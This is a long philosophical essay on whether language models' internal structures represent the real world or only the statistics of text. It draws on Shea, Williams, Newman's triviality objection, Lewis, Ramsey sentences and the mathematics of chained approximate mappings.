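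The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, built a general account on cases like this. The rat exploits the correspondence because it meets two conditions:

1. Processing inside the system is sensitive to the relation among the internal states. In the rat, how quickly one cell activates another affects which route it takes.
2. The system's success at a task depends on how well that relation fits a relation among the things outside.

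Both conditions exclude many correspondences. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One can rank the calls to match how high off the ground each predator lives. But no monkey compares one call with another before running for cover, so on Shea's account the calls represent the predators but not their heights.

The account also depends on details of the mechanism that are hard to establish. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp pointed out that a rat might store a list of steps it has taken, such as "from here to there". Shea agrees that, in that case, the activation of one cell by another would not represent nearness, even though the cells would still match the layout. Shea also accepts that researchers have not shown conclusively that the planning sequences guide rats' choices.

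If use largely determines what a correspondence represents, it is unclear what the correspondence itself adds. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, raised this doubt about Millikan's account of the honeybee's dance, in which the angle of the dance matches the direction of nectar relative to the sun. Once the function of each dance fixes which direction it stands for, an isomorphism between dances and directions follows automatically and explains nothing further. Artiga (2026) doubts more generally that structural representation can do what recent theorists want from it. The rat gives better support for the view that the correspondence matters, because the rat's brain uses the relation between cells to work out a route.

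### Two other explanations of a match

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this account to text-trained models. Suppose researchers find that a model's internal arrangement of countries and capitals matches the real one. One explanation is that the model represents real capitals, but Williams points out two competing explanations.

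The match may be a coincidence. Distances among points in a frog's pattern of brain activity might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies. The match may also be a by-product of another correspondence that the model does use. For example, the model may use a correspondence with patterns of word use, such as how often "Warsaw" appears near "Poland", and those patterns may themselves match the world. The match with real capitals would then be genuine, but the model would not be using it. Experiments could support or undermine this version of the text-only view.

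There is some evidence that models meet the first condition. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave models a worked example with France and Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the models added a vector to their internal state, which changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to a state that was leading towards "China", the answer moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and often it only raised the right city's rank among the possible answers. Williams conjectures that a model may compute the step from France to Paris and repeat it from Poland. If so, its processing would be sensitive to a relation between vectors.

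Søgaard thinks models already meet both conditions. He cites the same kind of vector arithmetic, along with studies in which models perform better the more closely their geometry matches that of a knowledge base or of a model for another language. However, a model that matches a knowledge base more closely probably also matches the patterns of text more closely, so these studies don't rule out the by-product explanation.

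### The moved capital

Whether a match contributes to success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but the news is slow to spread and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained also outputs "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

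Williams determines a system's task from the history that made it behave as it does. A frog snaps at small dark things in the air because enough of them were flies and fed its ancestors, so its task is to catch food, and it fails when it catches a pellet. A language model's history is its training. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting the writer's actual words, whether or not they are true. Preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer, can penalise an answer for being false. Williams concludes that a model trained only on next-token prediction has the task of predicting text, while a model that also receives preference training can have the task of answering truthfully.

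A model whose task is to predict text might represent the world in order to do it. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first work out a country's capital and then predict the answer the writer would probably give. Another model might make the same prediction from associations between words, without working out the capital. The task alone therefore doesn't show which correspondence a model uses.

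### Changing one fit at a time

Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would adjust the geometry of one layer so that it fitted the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and see how much the model's performance improved. Separately, they would adjust it to fit the statistics of the text. The two structures have to differ somewhere for this to work, and they probably do, since writers may well mention Australia with Sydney, or Nigeria with Lagos, more often than with the capital. If the adjustments are equally large, the model exploits the correspondence with the world when

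improvement from fitting the world > improvement from fitting the text.

Making a model's internal geometry match the world less closely should also hurt its performance more than making it match the text less closely. Researchers would measure performance by how probable the model makes the words people write if it was trained only on prediction, and by how often its answers are true if it had preference training. The same geometry could therefore pass the test under one measure and fail it under the other.

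Chen and colleagues came close to this experiment in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They used a probe to estimate where a model's internal state for a city ought to lie, given the city's real coordinates, and pushed the state towards that position or away from it. Pushing it away made the model much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could. Williams argues that because these models had learned only to predict text, Chen and colleagues should have scored them on probable words, not true answers. Williams also points out that they changed only the fit to real locations, and that without a similar change to the fit with text, nobody can tell which fit affected the models' performance.

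The full experiment would be a large improvement, but its result would depend on which features of text the researchers chose as the rival. Counting how often two names occur together is a crude measure. People nearly always continue "the capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a geometry fitted to such continuations would hardly differ from one fitted to the real capitals. The experiment could therefore give good evidence against the claim that a model's states are about word counts, but much weaker evidence against the broader claim that they are about what people would say.

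### Selecting for truth

In their argument about preference training, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are the goals it serves by doing so. In this training, raters rank a model's answers and may mark down one that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the model to score well with that network. Since raters usually favor honest or truthful answers, training tends to preserve states that help produce true ones. If the model later gives a false answer, it fails at something its training selected it to do, so the theory allows for error, as a theory of content must. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the model needn't be right very often. A prey animal may react to many predators that aren't there, because fleeing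 needlessly is less harmful than being eaten, but its alarm is still about predators.

They make a similar but more tentative case for tasks a user sets in a prompt. If the prompt pairs some colour names with their numerical colour codes and asks for the next code, the right answer depends on the colour and not only on which words usually follow. The model's weights don't change, so any function its states acquire this way disappears when the task ends. They also think prediction alone may be enough in limited domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the next legal move.

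They argue that CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions, does not represent the things in the photographs, because its training rewards only correct matches. This seems too strict. If training a model to predict moves can select for states that track a board, training one to match captions could select for states that track what the photographs show.

For Grindrod, the difficulty with such accounts is whether any function that training gives a model is really directed at the world.

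### What raters reward

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that such functions are not directed at the world. It argues that the features inside a model trained only on prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and ratings. The paper also argues that a system can understand things relevant to the world without having states directed at the world, so its conclusion does not rule out such understanding in language models.

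The point about beliefs is serious because the reward depends on what raters believe, even when they are wrong. Suppose most raters think that Toronto is the capital of Canada. A model that answers "Ottawa" will lose to one that answers "Toronto", and training will favour the states that produce the false answer. A frog's training is different, because a pellet does not feed the frog, no matter what anyone believes.

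Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters mostly believe Ottawa is the capital because it is. The fact and the raters' belief then both help to explain why the states behind "Ottawa" survived, and the question is whether the states are about the fact or the belief. Developers presumably collect ratings for truthfulness because they want true answers, and would discard the ratings if they discovered the mistake about Toronto. That is a reason to choose the fact, but it relies on what the developers intended. As Søgaard notes, an artefact's "proper function" may be what its makers designed it for or what selection favoured, and for language models these can differ.

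### Code that runs

Some training rewards a model without relying on a rater's beliefs. Developers can ask a model for a program, run the program on test cases and reward the model if the results are correct. A program that crashes gets no reward, even if every programmer who read it expected it to work. To write programs that pass, a model may need internal states that track, for instance, the value of a variable at a certain line. Training would then preserve those states because they match what the computer does. The claim that training selects only for agreement with human beliefs looks weak for facts of this kind.

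People still write the tests, and the tests may be incomplete. If every test of a sorting program uses a list of ten numbers, a program that can sort only lists of that length will pass. Training then selects for passing the tests, which is less than the programmer wanted, but whether a program passes is still a fact about a computer rather than anyone's opinion.

A greater limit is that running code shows what a program does, which seldom tells us anything about a place such as Lisbon. If the program calculates flight times and the test compares them with a printed table of distances, the test again measures the model against a human description. Developers could reward weather forecasts for Lisbon according to the next day's reading from a rain gauge there, so that the reward depended on the rain. But this method excludes most of history, because it works only for things that somebody can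 measure after the model has answered.

Coelho Mollo and Millière now regard models that control robots as among the most interesting cases, because their training connects what they perceive and do with physical success. They also point out that many current systems combine a language model with search, memory and tools for running code. In these systems, it is unclear whether the content belongs to the model or to the whole system.

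### A borrowed history

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects to applying this kind of theory to language models at all, so replacing raters with automatic tests would not meet the objection. The theory became plausible because of animals like the frog, which has to catch the same flies that its internal states track. With a language model, the raters are in contact with the world, and the model receives a number expressing their judgement of a piece of text. The model's history of selection is therefore connected to the world through other people. Cojocariu concludes that training selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, but does not put the model in contact with it.

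However, a state can be about the world even if its standard of success is borrowed. A sniffer dog has no use for cocaine. It learns to find the drug because a handler rewards it, and the handler may rely on a label to know which box the drug is in, but the dog still detects cocaine. The important difference is that the dog can smell the drug, whereas a text-trained model receives only words.

Cojocariu illustrates this second point by imagining settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "heavy", "outside" and "storm" soon changes to suit weak gravity, a lethal atmosphere and dust. The model, which learned from text written on Earth, still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. Its states change only when someone trains it on the settlers' text, so Cojocariu describes them as tracking text about a world rather than the world itself.

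The example shows that the model is out of date and can't correct itself, which matters to anyone relying on its advice, but it is weaker evidence about what the model represents. Someone who left Lisbon in 1754 and never heard about the earthquake would have kept believing that the royal palace stood by the river. That belief no longer changed as the city did, but it was still about the city, which is why the earthquake made it false. Cojocariu can answer that the emigrant once saw the palace. But a cousin in Brazil who knew of the palace only from the emigrant's letters would have been wrong about it in the same way.

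### Two identical models

If content depends on history, two models could have the same weights but differ in what their states are about. Søgaard finds this absurd. Suppose developers give a model preference training, but it already answers so well that the training changes nothing. Søgaard argues that, on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the model has reference after the training but not before, even though its weights are the same. On this view, if both versions were shared online and repeatedly copied, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending only on which version they came from.

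Defenders of historical theories can accept that identical things may differ in this way. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, although no test of the paper or ink would expose it, and it stays a forgery however many times it changes hands. Søgaard can't object to every such difference either, since he too holds that a model's place in chains of communication helps determine what its words refer to. The conclusion also sounds stranger when applied to understanding, which seems to be an ability that A and B must share. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the states of some models are about the world, and explicitly don't claim that the models understand.

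Another reply, specific to A and B, is that B has a history that A lacks, even though B's weights never changed. Preference training would have altered B's states if they had led to false answers. Similarly, natural selection can keep a trait the same for millions of years by eliminating the animals that lack it, and the trait still has a function. Alternatively, A may have represented the world all along as a means of predicting text, as Williams allows, in which case A and B need not differ in what they represent.

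Søgaard makes the same point with two more cases. In the first, two companies train copies of the same model, one to be non-sexist and the other to be socialist, and the copies end up identical. In the second, two models differ only in the hundredth decimal place of one weight, yet one counts as understanding and the other doesn't. A historical theory can soften the second result by allowing function to come in degrees, as it presumably did when the first frogs evolved.

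A drawback of the historical view is that content no longer helps to predict what a model will do. A and B will give the same answer to every question, and an engineer who has lost the records cannot tell which is which. Shea defends the appeal to history by arguing that content explains success. Processes such as learning favour systems that reach the same result reliably in varied conditions, and using internal states that match the world is a good way to do that. B still has the states it has partly because its past answers were true, whereas A still has its states because its predictions matched what people wrote.

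## Newman's objection that shared structure is trivial

Shea requires use as well as correspondence, partly because a correspondence alone is so easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman gave the sharpest version of that objection in 1928, in response to Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that someone who knew only this structure would know only how many things there are. If he was right, a language model that had learned only the structure of the world would likewise have learned only how many things it contains.

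### Four cities in a line

From south to north, the four cities used earlier are Athens, Lisbon, Madrid and Rome. Among these four, the relation "immediately north of" holds for three pairs: Lisbon and Athens, Madrid and Lisbon, and Rome and Madrid. If we forget which cities these are and what the relation is, we are left with a pattern, *W*, which is a chain of four things with a first and a last.

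Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, says two systems have the same structure when they are isomorphic, so any other chain of four things also has the structure *W*.

Now suppose somebody says only that there is some relation that gives four things the structure *W*. Take any four things at all, such as a teapot, the Moon, Napoleon and the number 7. In the logic Russell used, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so we can always make one to order:

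1. Put the four things in any order and call them *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄.
2. Let *R* be the relation that holds for the pairs (*x*₂, *x*₁), (*x*₃, *x*₂) and (*x*₄, *x*₃), and for no others.
3. Pair Athens with *x*₁, Lisbon with *x*₂, Madrid with *x*₃ and Rome with *x*₄. One city is then immediately north of another exactly when *R* holds between their partners.

So *R* has the structure *W*. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to order four things, and each order gives a different set of pairs, so 24 different relations among the teapot and the other three things have this structure. The same is true of every other collection of four things. We can therefore infer only that there are four things from the fact that some relation among them has the structure *W*.

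The recipe works for any pattern and any number of things. If *f* pairs the members of the original system one-to-one with the members of a new collection, we can define a relation *R* that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when the original relation holds between *a* and *b*. As Newman understood him, Russell held that we know some relation gives the world a certain structure, but not which relation it is. That claim would be true of any world with enough things in it.

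The claim is not trivial if we say which relation we mean. Suppose a model has four internal points in a row, and we ask whether their order matches "immediately north of" among the four cities. There are again 24 ways to pair the points with the cities, and only one preserves the relation. A claim that the model's point for "Athens" comes first, its point for "Lisbon" second, and so on could therefore easily be wrong. Newman did not object to claims like this, which concern the structure that a specific relation gives to specific things.

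The claim needs the pairing as well as the relation. If we fix "immediately north of" but may pair points with cities however we like, one of the 24 pairings is certain to work, because any two chains of four things match. (Whether a less regular pattern could settle the pairing by itself is a separate problem.)

### Russell's letter

Russell replied to Newman on 24 April 1928. He wrote that Newman had made it "entirely obvious" that Russell's statements about knowing only structure were "either false or trivial", and that he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed it himself. He said he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events belong to one continuous space and time, and that several events can share a common region, a relation he called co-punctuality. People can perceive that relation among their own percepts. On this amended view, what we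 know about the unperceived world is its structure with respect to a relation we have experienced.

Grattan-Guinness (2012), in *Logic, Topology and Physics*, prints the letters and describes what came of the concession. Russell never published a reply, and in 1944 he said he was surprised that anybody questioned the causal theory of perception. But in *Human Knowledge* (1948) he required the relation that orders space-time to come from experience, since otherwise a statement about its geometry would have no substantial empirical content.

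Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks Russell conceded less than this. Russell remarked in passing that a claim about the number of things is not quite trivial if the number is finite, and Landini suspects he meant "not finite". Russell constructed points in space using a well-ordering of events, in which every group of events has a first member. All well-orderings of four things have the same pattern, so the number determines the structure, but infinitely many things can be well-ordered in different patterns. For example, the series 1, 2, 3 and so on differs in pattern from the same series with one extra thing after all the others. Landini concludes Russell had an adequate answer to the objection as he understood it. However, any collection that can be put in the first of these orders can also be put in the second, so Newman's argument still works if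 we aren't told which relation orders the things.

Newman had foreseen the appeal to a directly known relation, and he saw two difficulties with it. We learn what nearness is from pairs of percepts, such as two neighbouring patches of colour, and we would have to extend that idea to the inside of an atom. Russell would also need to explain why we know this one relation directly and nothing else that goes beyond structure. In his reply to Russell's letter, Newman said he was more comfortable with succession, because he thought he could grasp directly what it means for unperceived things to happen one after another, whereas his idea of separation in space came from qualities of his percepts.

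### Which relations count

The suspicious step in the derivation is treating any set of pairs as a relation. Nobody who says that the world has a certain structure means an arbitrary list like the one about the teapot. Newman considered this reply, which distinguishes "real" relations from "fictitious" ones that are only lists. He answered that real relations are easy to find too. Suppose we have named four events *a*, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" does this, and it is more than a list.

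The four cities provide a better example, because the alphabetical order of their English names happens to match their order from south to north. "Next in the alphabet after" and "immediately north of" therefore hold for the same pairs, though they wouldn't if we added Berlin. Alphabetical order is a real relation, so the demand for real relations doesn't exclude it. Newman thought his opponents would have to require the relations to be "important", but we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it holds between.

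Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt*, also from 1928, where he tried to describe the objects of science by structure alone. Rothschild, in *Structure, Knowledge, and Ostension*, credits both Carnap and Newman with discovering the argument. Carnap's remedy was to admit only what he called founded relations, which Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, explain as real physical relations that people can experience. They adopt a version of the remedy and accept that doing so means giving up pure structuralism. A scientist who says that a theory is about particles, genes, or markets has already gone beyond describing structure. Bueno and Meier also cite Steven French and Juha Saatsi, who doubt that anyone has ever held a purely structural view of scientific theories.

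This is a good answer for relations that people experience. Someone in Lisbon can learn what north is by facing away from the midday sun. It helps less with electrons, which were the sort of thing Russell wanted structure for.

David Lewis dropped the requirement of experience. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) held that some classes of things are objectively more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are better candidates for our words to refer to. The class of all silver things is a good candidate, the class of all metal things is slightly worse, and most other classes are hopeless. Lewis weighed naturalness against how many of our statements an interpretation makes true. According to MacBride (2021), in *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics*, Lewis counted Carnap among his predecessors in metaphysics, and Carnap's founded relations are a forerunner of natural ones.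 MacBride also explains that Lewis measured a property's naturalness by the length of its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties.

Lewis's restriction rules out the teapot, and it probably favours latitude over alphabetical order. But the restriction can't be enough for representation. The distances among asteroids in another galaxy are as natural as any relation on Earth, and the frog whose brain activity happens to match those distances still doesn't represent the asteroids.

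Melia and Saatsi (2006), in *Ramseyfication and theoretical content*, consider several such restrictions, to relations that are natural, intrinsic, qualitative or causal. They then try a different kind of reply, which strengthens what we say about the unknown relation with phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". For example, the more northerly of two European cities has the longer midsummer day by physical law, and the longest day of the year is about 25 minutes longer in Rome than in Athens. No law connects alphabetical order with daylight, so the claim that the unknown relation is linked by law to longer days excludes alphabetical order, even though it agrees with the order by latitude for these four cities.

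The reply may still need the restriction to natural relations that it was meant to replace. A critic can choose a separate set of pairs to fit the length of the days in each physically possible situation, then call the whole collection one relation. That relation matches day length in every such situation, so the law holds. The critic's choice can be rejected as not a proper relation, but that again requires relations to be natural.

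*Cosmology as Representation* (2026) offers a more recent variant for structural realism about the universe. It identifies structure by how it limits what we may infer, whichever mathematical representation we use. This excludes relations constructed after the fact. But the limits come from correlations in the data that any adequate theory must reproduce, so a sceptic could accept all of them as facts about observations.

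### Ramsey sentences

Another reply is to give up describing everything structurally and keep the ordinary meanings of words for what we can observe. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, suggested in 1929 how to do it. Take a theory *T*(*O*, *N*), where *O* stands for its observational terms and *N* for its theoretical ones, and replace it with

∃*X* *T*(*O*, *X*).

"Electrons leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "There is a kind of thing whose members leave tracks in cloud chambers." The new sentence drops the word "electrons" but keeps "tracks" with its ordinary meaning, so it would be false if there were no tracks.

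Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II* credits William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman with first turning Newman's objection against this proposal, in 1985. The variable *X* can take any set of things or pairs as its value, so we can construct a suitable one, as we did for the teapot. The Ramsey sentence is therefore true as long as the theory fits everything observable and there are enough unobserved things. Structural realists wanted to claim more than that. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that the resulting position hardly differs from constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory commits us only to what it implies about observable things.

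Limiting the range of *X*, the obvious repair, may not be enough. If Ramsey sentences captured structure, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that this criterion is implausible even when the range is limited.

### More theory to reinterpret

In the late 1970s Hilary Putnam arrived at a similar argument about language as a whole, which Lewis credits Newman with anticipating. Suppose our words refer to whatever makes our best total theory of the world true. In almost any world with enough things in it, some way of assigning those things to our words makes the theory true, so it could hardly be false.

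The physicist Jochen Szangolies has applied Newman's objection to language models in an essay that draws on an example of permuted cats from the philosopher Tim Button. A small case shows how such a permutation works. Suppose there are three cats, Ada, who is black, Bruno, who is white, and Cleo, who is ginger. Shift each name along by one, so that "Ada" refers to Bruno, "Bruno" to Cleo and "Cleo" to Ada. Shift the colour words as well, so that "black" applies to whichever cat comes next after a black one. "Ada is black" now means that Bruno comes next after a black cat, which is true. In general, if π is the shuffle, *a* the original bearer of a name and *F* the set of things to which a word originally applied, then

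π(*a*) is in π(*F*) if and only if *a* is in *F*.

Every sentence has the same truth value under both readings. A model trained on true sentences about the cats would therefore have exactly the same training text under either one, so if only relations among words fixed their reference, nothing would make "Ada" refer to Ada. Shifting only the names would be detectable. For example, as long as "north of" keeps its meaning, 23 of the 24 ways to assign the names of our four cities make at least one true sentence about "north of" false.

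A natural response is that the people who wrote "Ada is black" were looking at Ada, so perhaps a word has to refer to whatever caused people to use it as they do. Putnam replied that this proposal, like any similar one, only adds another statement to our theory. Someone can reinterpret "cause" along with every other word, so that the statement "words refer to what causes their use" is also true under the shuffled reading.

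Lewis thought that this confused the constraint with our description of it. The constraint requires our words to actually stand in the right relation to what they refer to, which takes more than an interpretation that makes our description of that relation true. He admitted that a challenger can always ask how the words of the reply got their meaning, and that no reply can satisfy a challenger who keeps asking. But the reply may still be correct, and the reference of its words may be fixed in just the way it describes. Landini sees the dispute over natural properties as a stalemate, because for Putnam, which properties are physical again depends on the theory we adopt.

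Lewis's distinction seems right, and it matters in practice for language models. Training a model on more sentences about how words refer gives it more text, which anyone can reinterpret along with the rest. But how the model acquired its states is a fact about the model that reinterpreting its training text doesn't change.

### What a fit with latitude shows

Williams describes work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from language models' internal activity. Newman's result can seem like a reason to dismiss such evidence of a map inside a model, since finding a match might be unremarkable if one always exists.

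But a model's states need not match *latitude*. Newman's derivation requires the freedom to choose both the relation and how states are paired with objects. Here the researcher chooses latitude in advance and pairs the model's state for "Athens" with Athens, so neither is free. If the model's points were unrelated to geography, they would have a 1 in 24 chance of putting four cities in the right order, and a 1 in 3,628,800 chance for ten cities.

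Some of the triviality returns if researchers search for a relation that fits. Someone who compared the order of the four points with 24 unrelated rankings, such as rainfall, age or number of bridges, would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. Fitting a probe and scoring it only on the same cities is much the same kind of search.

Votsis makes a related point, which Bueno and Meier take up. Someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects gets the same total as someone who adds the numbers on paper, but also learns something about the objects. Peter Ainsworth objects that reaching a result by observation doesn't in itself make it important. That is fair in general, but no one could have worked out from mathematics alone that a model's vectors would fit the latitudes of cities.

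However, the researcher chose latitude, and nothing in the model determined that choice. Another researcher could take the same four points and report a perfect match with alphabetical order. Testing more cities would show that this match is a coincidence, but it would not distinguish latitude from "has a longer midsummer day than", which ranks all the cities of Europe in the same order. Requiring a lawful connection would not help either, since the connection with day length is also lawful. How the model uses the order could distinguish the two, for instance whether it uses it to answer questions about distances or about sunsets.

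Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, argues that the triviality objection misunderstands what people mean when they claim an isomorphism. Mathematicians who ask whether the fractions have the same order as the whole numbers already have both orders in mind, and would not accept a new order invented to make the answer yes. Outside mathematics, Isaac adds, we also need a reason to expect a match, such as a mechanism that produces it. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel knew in the 1950s that nerves carry the pattern on a cat's retina to its visual cortex, but they didn't know which features the cells there respond to. They tried spots of light and various pictures without success, until a cell fired when a slide went too far into the projector and its edge moved across the screen.

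Language models also have such a mechanism, since people describe the world and the models learn from those descriptions. This gives us good reason to expect some match between a model's internal structure and latitude, but we can't tell from this whether the model represents latitude or only what writers say about it.

### Relations among tokens

Russell's and Carnap's replies both start from relations that somebody has experienced. If a text-trained model has direct access to any relations, they are relations among tokens, such as one token coming before another or two appearing in the same passage. Starting from these, a model could know the structure of its training text in a way that escapes Newman's objection, but a defender of the text-only view would say that this structure is just what it knows. To know about cities in the same way, the model would have to get from "comes before"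 to "lies south of". That is a larger step than the one Newman worried about, because people extend the same relation, nearness, from one part of space to another.

Dates seem more promising than places because tokens follow one another, as the kings of Portugal did. Newman thought succession was the relation we could most safely apply to things we haven't perceived. But a model usually processes all the positions in a passage together during training, so for the model, "earlier in the text" need not mean earlier in time.

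Ramsey's method does no better, because a text-trained model's observational terms would all be about tokens. Its theory of the four cities would be roughly that there are four things, an assignment of the four names to them, and a relation among them, such that writers put "is north of" between two names when the relation holds between the things named. Any four things will satisfy this theory if writers use the phrase consistently. The model would have a correct theory of what people write and an estimate of how many things they write about.

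Lewis's reply and the appeal to physical necessity are more useful here, because neither requires the model to have experienced anything. If Athens had been north of Rome, geographers would have said so, and training would have arranged the model's points differently, but the alphabetical order of the names would have stayed the same. So in a sense the model's arrangement depends on latitude and not on the alphabet, whether or not the model can detect this.

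This dependence doesn't show whether the model's states are about latitude or reported latitude, though, because moving Athens would have changed both. Latitude is slightly more natural by Lewis's measure, since "people describe it as further north" takes longer to define than "further north". A critic could reply that the states are about patterns of word use, such as which names appear near "north", which can be defined without mentioning latitude.

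The strictest form of structural realism about language models therefore fails. A model that knew only that *some* relation arranges the cities in a line would know only how many cities there were. The milder claim, that the model represents the relation "north of" without knowing what the cities are like, survives only if something besides structure ties the model's states to that relation. Rothschild thinks pointing does this for people, and the objection has no force against anyone who accepts that it does. A text-trained model can't point at anything, but its training text may provide the tie, since many of the people who wrote it had been to Athens and knew which way was north.

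## How much structure survives two approximate mappings

A model trained on text can get "north of" right only if the relation survives two steps, from the world into people's writing and from the writing into the model. Exact mappings can be chained without loss, but only for relations that both steps preserve. The London Underground diagram, for example, keeps the order of the stations on each line but not the distances between them. A model that learned the diagram perfectly would get the order right but could still be badly wrong about the distances.

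Both steps also have to preserve the same things. Suppose that books describe 80 out of 100 cities correctly, and that a model faithfully reproduces what the books say about 80 of the 100. At worst, the model's 20 errors all fall on cities that the books describe correctly, which leaves 60. If the two sets of errors are independent, about 64 cities remain. The loss is greater for relations, because a relation between two cities survives only if both cities do. In the worst case, the remaining 60 cities form 1,770 pairs, 36 per cent of the original 4,950.

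Coverage matters when people combine results from different studies. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data* (2024) compares three kinds of data about words, and each comparison uses only the words that both datasets contain. The text–behaviour and behaviour–brain scores may therefore come from different sets of words. Anyone who chains the two scores can draw conclusions only about words that appear in all three datasets.

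### Errors in distance

Suppose a guidebook gives every distance to within *e*₁ of the true figure, and a model's internal distances, converted to kilometres, are all within *e*₂ of the guidebook's. For any two cities,

|model − world| ≤ |model − book| + |book − world| ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂.

The two errors may partly cancel, but together they can change a distance by at most *e*₁ + *e*₂. In the worst case, the shorter of two distances grows by that amount and the longer one shrinks by the same amount, so their order is preserved if they originally differ by more than 2(*e*₁ + *e*₂).

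The table applies this to the four cities used earlier. The guidebook's and the model's distances are invented, with errors of at most 100 km at each step.

| Pair | World (km, approx.) | Guidebook (km) | Model (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon–Madrid | 500 | 580 | 640 |
| Rome–Athens | 1,050 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Madrid–Rome | 1,360 | 1,260 | 1,160 |
| Lisbon–Rome | 1,860 | 1,800 | 1,750 |
| Madrid–Athens | 2,370 | 2,390 | 2,350 |
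| Lisbon–Athens | 2,850 | 2,760 | 2,800 |

Here 2(*e*₁ + *e*₂) is 400 km. Of the 15 possible comparisons between two of these distances, 14 involve a larger difference than that, so errors of this size could not reverse them. Lisbon and Athens, for instance, must remain the furthest apart. The exception is the comparison between Rome–Athens and Madrid–Rome, which differ by only 310 km and are reversed in the model. Of the other three cities, Athens is the nearest to Rome, but in the model Madrid is. One step alone could not have reversed the true order, because errors of 100 km can reverse only differences of up to 200 km. Errors like these preserve the coarse layout but can change which city is nearest to another.

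Comparisons between real models have found almost the opposite. Earlier work had reported that the overall geometries of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, re-examined this using 1,024 pairs of images and texts. They point out that models with longer vectors get higher similarity scores by chance, and that picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the scores further. They corrected for both effects by comparing the scores with those for shuffled pairs. The correlation between the language models' ability and one measure of overall similarity then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based only on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Better models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about the distances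 between items.

This is compatible with the calculation for the four cities, which assumed that errors are equally large at every distance. Suppose instead that each step can multiply or divide any distance by up to 1.1. Two steps can then change a distance by a factor of up to 1.21, and the order of two distances is preserved if one is more than 1.21², or about 1.46, times the other. In the model, a town 100 km away would still be closer than one 200 km away, but towns 2,000 km and 2,500 km away might swap order. So what survives depends on both the size of the errors and how they vary with distance. Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other, not with the world, so we can't infer from their result which pattern holds for geography.

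### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

In the example, we knew which description and which internal state belonged to each city. Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two sets of points without that knowledge, using only the distances within each set. Take any way of matching the points of one set with those of the other. Whenever it matches *x* with *y* and *x*′ with *y*′, compute the mismatch

|*d*(*x*, *x*′) − *d*(*y*, *y*′)|.

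In its simplest form, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is the smallest average mismatch that any matching between the two sets can achieve, including matchings that split one point among several partners. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), it is a true distance and is zero only when the two sets have the same shape.

A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than one through a third point. Here, the distance from world to model is at most the distance from world to text plus the distance from text to model. *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov–Wasserstein Learning* (2026) proves this by joining the best matching of world with text to the best matching of text with model. Under the joined matching, each mismatch between world and model is at most the sum of the mismatches between world and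 text and between text and model, so the average mismatch is at most the sum of the two averages. The best direct matching of world with model is at least as good as the joined one.

The guarantee concerns only shape, so a small distance doesn't show that the best matching pairs Athens with "Athens". It also assumes that every point has a partner, although texts leave many things out. Suppose we use a distance that can ignore one city in five. If world and text agree perfectly on four cities, and text and model also agree perfectly on four, both distances are zero. But if the city ignored is different in each case, world and model agree on only three, and ignoring one city still leaves a mismatch. *Metric properties of partial and robust Gromov-Wasserstein distances* (2024) shows that one distance of this kind violates the triangle inequality and satisfies only a weaker version of it.

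### Chaining correlations

Published studies usually report correlations, which, unlike errors, don't carry over from one step to the next. For example, in the sample of films in *Paradoxes in Film Ratings*, newer films tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.509), and longer films tended to have higher ratings (0.318). But newer films did not tend to have higher ratings. The correlation between year and rating was −0.148, small enough to be due to chance.

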